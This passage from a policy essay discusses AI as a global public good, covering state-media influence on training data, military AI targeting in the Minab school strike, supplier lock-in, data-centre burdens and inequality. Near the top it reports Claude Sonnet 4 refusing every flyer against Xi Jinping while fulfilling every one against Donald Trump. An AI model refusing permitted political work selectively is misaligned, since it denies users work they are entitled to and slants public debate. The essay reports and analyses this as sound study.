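| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 24% | 23% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five for a flyer against Donald Trump. The requests came from Australia, where the user did not risk prison for either flyer. A developer might defend refusing in a country where a user could go to prison for insulting a king. The Board could not tell what caused the refusals, and newer models may behave differently.

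Training data could explain some political slant, but not the refusals. In the 2026 *Nature* study *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found 3.1 million documents in a public training dataset that matched Chinese state-coordinated media. They trained an older Llama model on just 6,400 such documents. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. Nine people compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese version more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of cases.

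Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, points out that neither this study nor the Board's shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. A government may not need to manipulate models deliberately, because state media are usually free to read and copy, while many independent newspapers charge for access. The cheapest text for training a model may therefore also be the most slanted.

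Surveillance is harder to measure. Basu notes that China has exported facial recognition systems to Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America, but attributes the spread of internet controls mainly to politics within each country. Democracies such as India and Indonesia also use these controls. A government that wants to watch its citizens can buy the equipment from several suppliers.

The best defense of leaving out rights is that human rights treaties already apply to AI, so an agreement about sharing it doesn't have to repeat them. This defense is weaker for countries that have not accepted the treaties, such as China, which signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. WAICO sets no rights standard for members, so a government could use the AI help it receives to track its critics without breaking a condition of membership.

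### War

WAICO and the UN's new Panel and Dialogue cover only civilian AI. The General Assembly deals with military AI in separate resolutions, including 79/239 of December 2024, which affirms that the laws of war apply to military uses. This separation makes agreement easier, but the same model can have both civilian and military uses. A model that transcribes Swahili for a clinic can also transcribe intercepted phone calls for an army.

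The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how much the civilian agreements leave out. Senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude was part of the system, which reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That day, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), and most accounts say at least 120 children were killed.

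The press accounts broadly agree that the United States carried out the strike and that its intelligence was out of date. Just Security describes a preliminary American inquiry that found US forces probably responsible and traced the error to old target data. Years earlier, an analyst had noticed changes at the site, but others missed the note, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

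The role of AI in the strike on an Iranian school is still in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site and that investigators counted over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) relays that list, but its headline mentions only AI. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, and officials have called an AI error unlikely. In the opinion of David Petraeus, a retired American general, a human made the final decision.

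The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its own report. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in October officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections, and that the United States had not admitted to the strike. *Newsweek* reported on 26 November that the findings were still unpublished.

These accounts may all be partly right. Maven could have recommended the site because its data were old, and an officer could have approved the strike without checking. In that case, the software worked as designed and a person was in control, but the children were still not protected. If ten teams had reviewed 1,000 targets around the clock for a day, each team would have had about 14 minutes per target, which is little time to find out that a building has become a school.

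US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is sensible if the software compares new satellite images with old ones, which people evidently lacked the time to do. It will help less if officers trust the second system the way they may have trusted the first.

Supporters of the civilian-only approach can argue, probably correctly, that no military power would join an organisation that could inspect its targeting. But the International Atomic Energy Agency offers a compromise. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and also checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. WAICO has no such power, and it would be hard to create one because copying a model's weights doesn't leave a shortfall for inspectors to notice, as diverting uranium does.

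### Dependence on a supplier

A free AI system can become expensive to leave. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a ministry accepts a free foreign system instead of one that costs $2 million a year. It builds 40 applications on the free system, and moving them elsewhere would cost $6 million. Once the supplier starts charging, the ministry would save money by switching only if staying would cost over $6 million more in total than using the alternative.

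A gift can be worth accepting even if it creates dependence. If the system is free for five years, the ministry saves $10 million and comes out ahead even if it later loses the full $6 million. If it is free for only one year, the ministry saves $2 million and could end up $4 million worse off. Other demands may be worse than higher prices. For example, a supplier's government could ask for a vote at the UN, and the ministry would have to weigh its answer against 40 applications.

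In the CEIAS expert collection, Alicia García Herrero says that American companies lock users into their own platforms, while Veronika Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. For example, a nurse who uses a Chinese model can be affected by its restrictions on certain topics without ever reading a Chinese policy paper.

Open weights and competing suppliers are the best answer to this problem. If the ministry keeps its own data and tests every application on two models from the start, leaving might cost $2 million instead of $6 million. But open weights don't remove the dependence on foreign chips or the political restrictions that developers have trained into a model. The ministries that most need free AI are also the least likely to have engineers who can undo those restrictions.

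### Public promises, private products

Governments promise to share AI, but companies make most of it and decide what to charge. In July 2026 Xi urged countries to encourage open source, but in November Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship model private. Alibaba didn't break a promise, because it was the government that had promised to share. China's regulator could stop an AI service from launching, but the rules Pan and Xu describe cover content and security, not sharing.

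Patents add to the problem. Okolo and Raji report that China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%. Patent counts are a poor measure of the patents' value, but a published technique isn't free to use if somebody holds a patent on it in the user's country.

Private companies can produce public goods. A city can pay a contractor to light its streets, and governments could pay a company to publish a model's weights. If a developer expected to earn $800 million by keeping the weights private, eighty governments could match that by paying $10 million each. Each government would be tempted to let the others pay, and a better model might come out within a year. But a purchase would at least replace a vague promise with a contract that names a supplier and a delivery date.

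Aneja and Gupta make a related complaint about Geneva, where participants discussed corporate power but seldom identified who was responsible for particular harms. Companies can easily endorse the idea that humanity should share AI because it doesn't require them to do anything.

### Who bears the costs

Samuelson's condition compares the total value of one more unit of a public good to its users with the cost of that unit. It does not address whether the people who benefit also bear the cost.

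Data centres draw their electricity and water from local supplies. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, but 22% of Ireland's metered electricity, according to its statistics office. Much of the computing done there serves customers elsewhere. The effect of water use depends even more on location. Evaporating a million litres a day may matter little in a rainy region, but in a dry one that could be the daily supply of 10,000 people using 100 litres each. Okolo and Raji note that the African Union's AI strategy lists carbon emissions, electronic waste and threats to water supplies among its environmental risks.

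Some of the human work behind AI is also done far from its main customers. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI's systems could learn to recognise them. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI contracted to pay their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its other costs. The workers helped to supply a global public good in the sense that they made chatbots safer for people around the world, and they bore much of the psychological harm involved.

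The usual reply is that these burdens come with jobs, taxes and investment, and that a country can refuse a data centre or charge it more for water. Ireland is rich enough to do so, but a poorer government may fear that the company will go to a neighbouring country instead. A regional agreement on minimum water charges would help, because the neighbour would have to charge them too.

### Inequality within countries

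Comparisons between nations can hide the people who gain nothing. Suppose that in a country of 100 people, ten earn $50 a day and ninety earn $5, and AI raises the incomes of the ten by 20%:

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten richest people, each | $50 | $60 | +20% |
| Ninety others, each | $5 | $5 | 0% |
| National average | $9.50 | $10.50 | +10.5% |

If incomes in rich countries rose by 5% and average income in a poorer country rose faster, the relative gap between them would narrow, even if nine-tenths of the people in the poorer country gained nothing. A trial in Kenya suggests how this can happen, since the AI business adviser it tested helped only owners whose businesses were already doing well. Aneja and Gupta argue that power is also unequal within nations, so inviting a government official to take part does not give villagers a say.

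Governments would reply that distribution within a country is their own business, and that they can tax the winners, as some do. A donor can respect that and still ask for better figures, such as how many people in the poorest fifth of the population used a service and what they gained. A service's design also affects who can use it. The Ghanaian tutor reached pupils through basic phones, and an app for the latest smartphone would have missed many of them.

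### Other ways to frame the problem

A human-rights framing would start from what a person can demand of a government or company. It would cover protesters and journalists, whom the public-good framing leaves out. The Oversight Board, for example, wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has shaped an answer. This would take little effort and would help users of both Chinese and American models. But a right to information doesn't determine who should buy chips for Malawi, and a government that violates its critics' rights may ignore this one too.

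If AI were treated as a *commons*, the people who contribute to it would make its rules together. Hausa speakers, for example, could decide who may train on their recordings and what they should get in return. But successful commons, such as village fisheries, usually depend on excluding outsiders and noticing who breaks the rules, and neither is possible once a model's weights are on thousands of computers.

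An *infrastructure* framing would compare AI with electricity or railways, which many countries leave to private companies but regulate. A regulator could set prices, require service in remote districts and forbid a supplier to cut off a hospital without notice. This approach deals well with private ownership and the cost of chips, but it is weaker across borders, because Kenya's regulator has little power over a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Regulators also work slowly, and the best model may change several times before they set a price.

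*Fair trade in technology* would focus on terms of exchange that buyers can check, such as decent pay for data workers, a share of revenue for communities that supply data, and contracts that let customers leave. But trade helps people who have something to sell or money to spend, so a clinic with neither would get nothing. Trade also offers no reason to pay for a storm warning or a safety test that anyone can use for free, and the idea of a public good is most useful in those cases.
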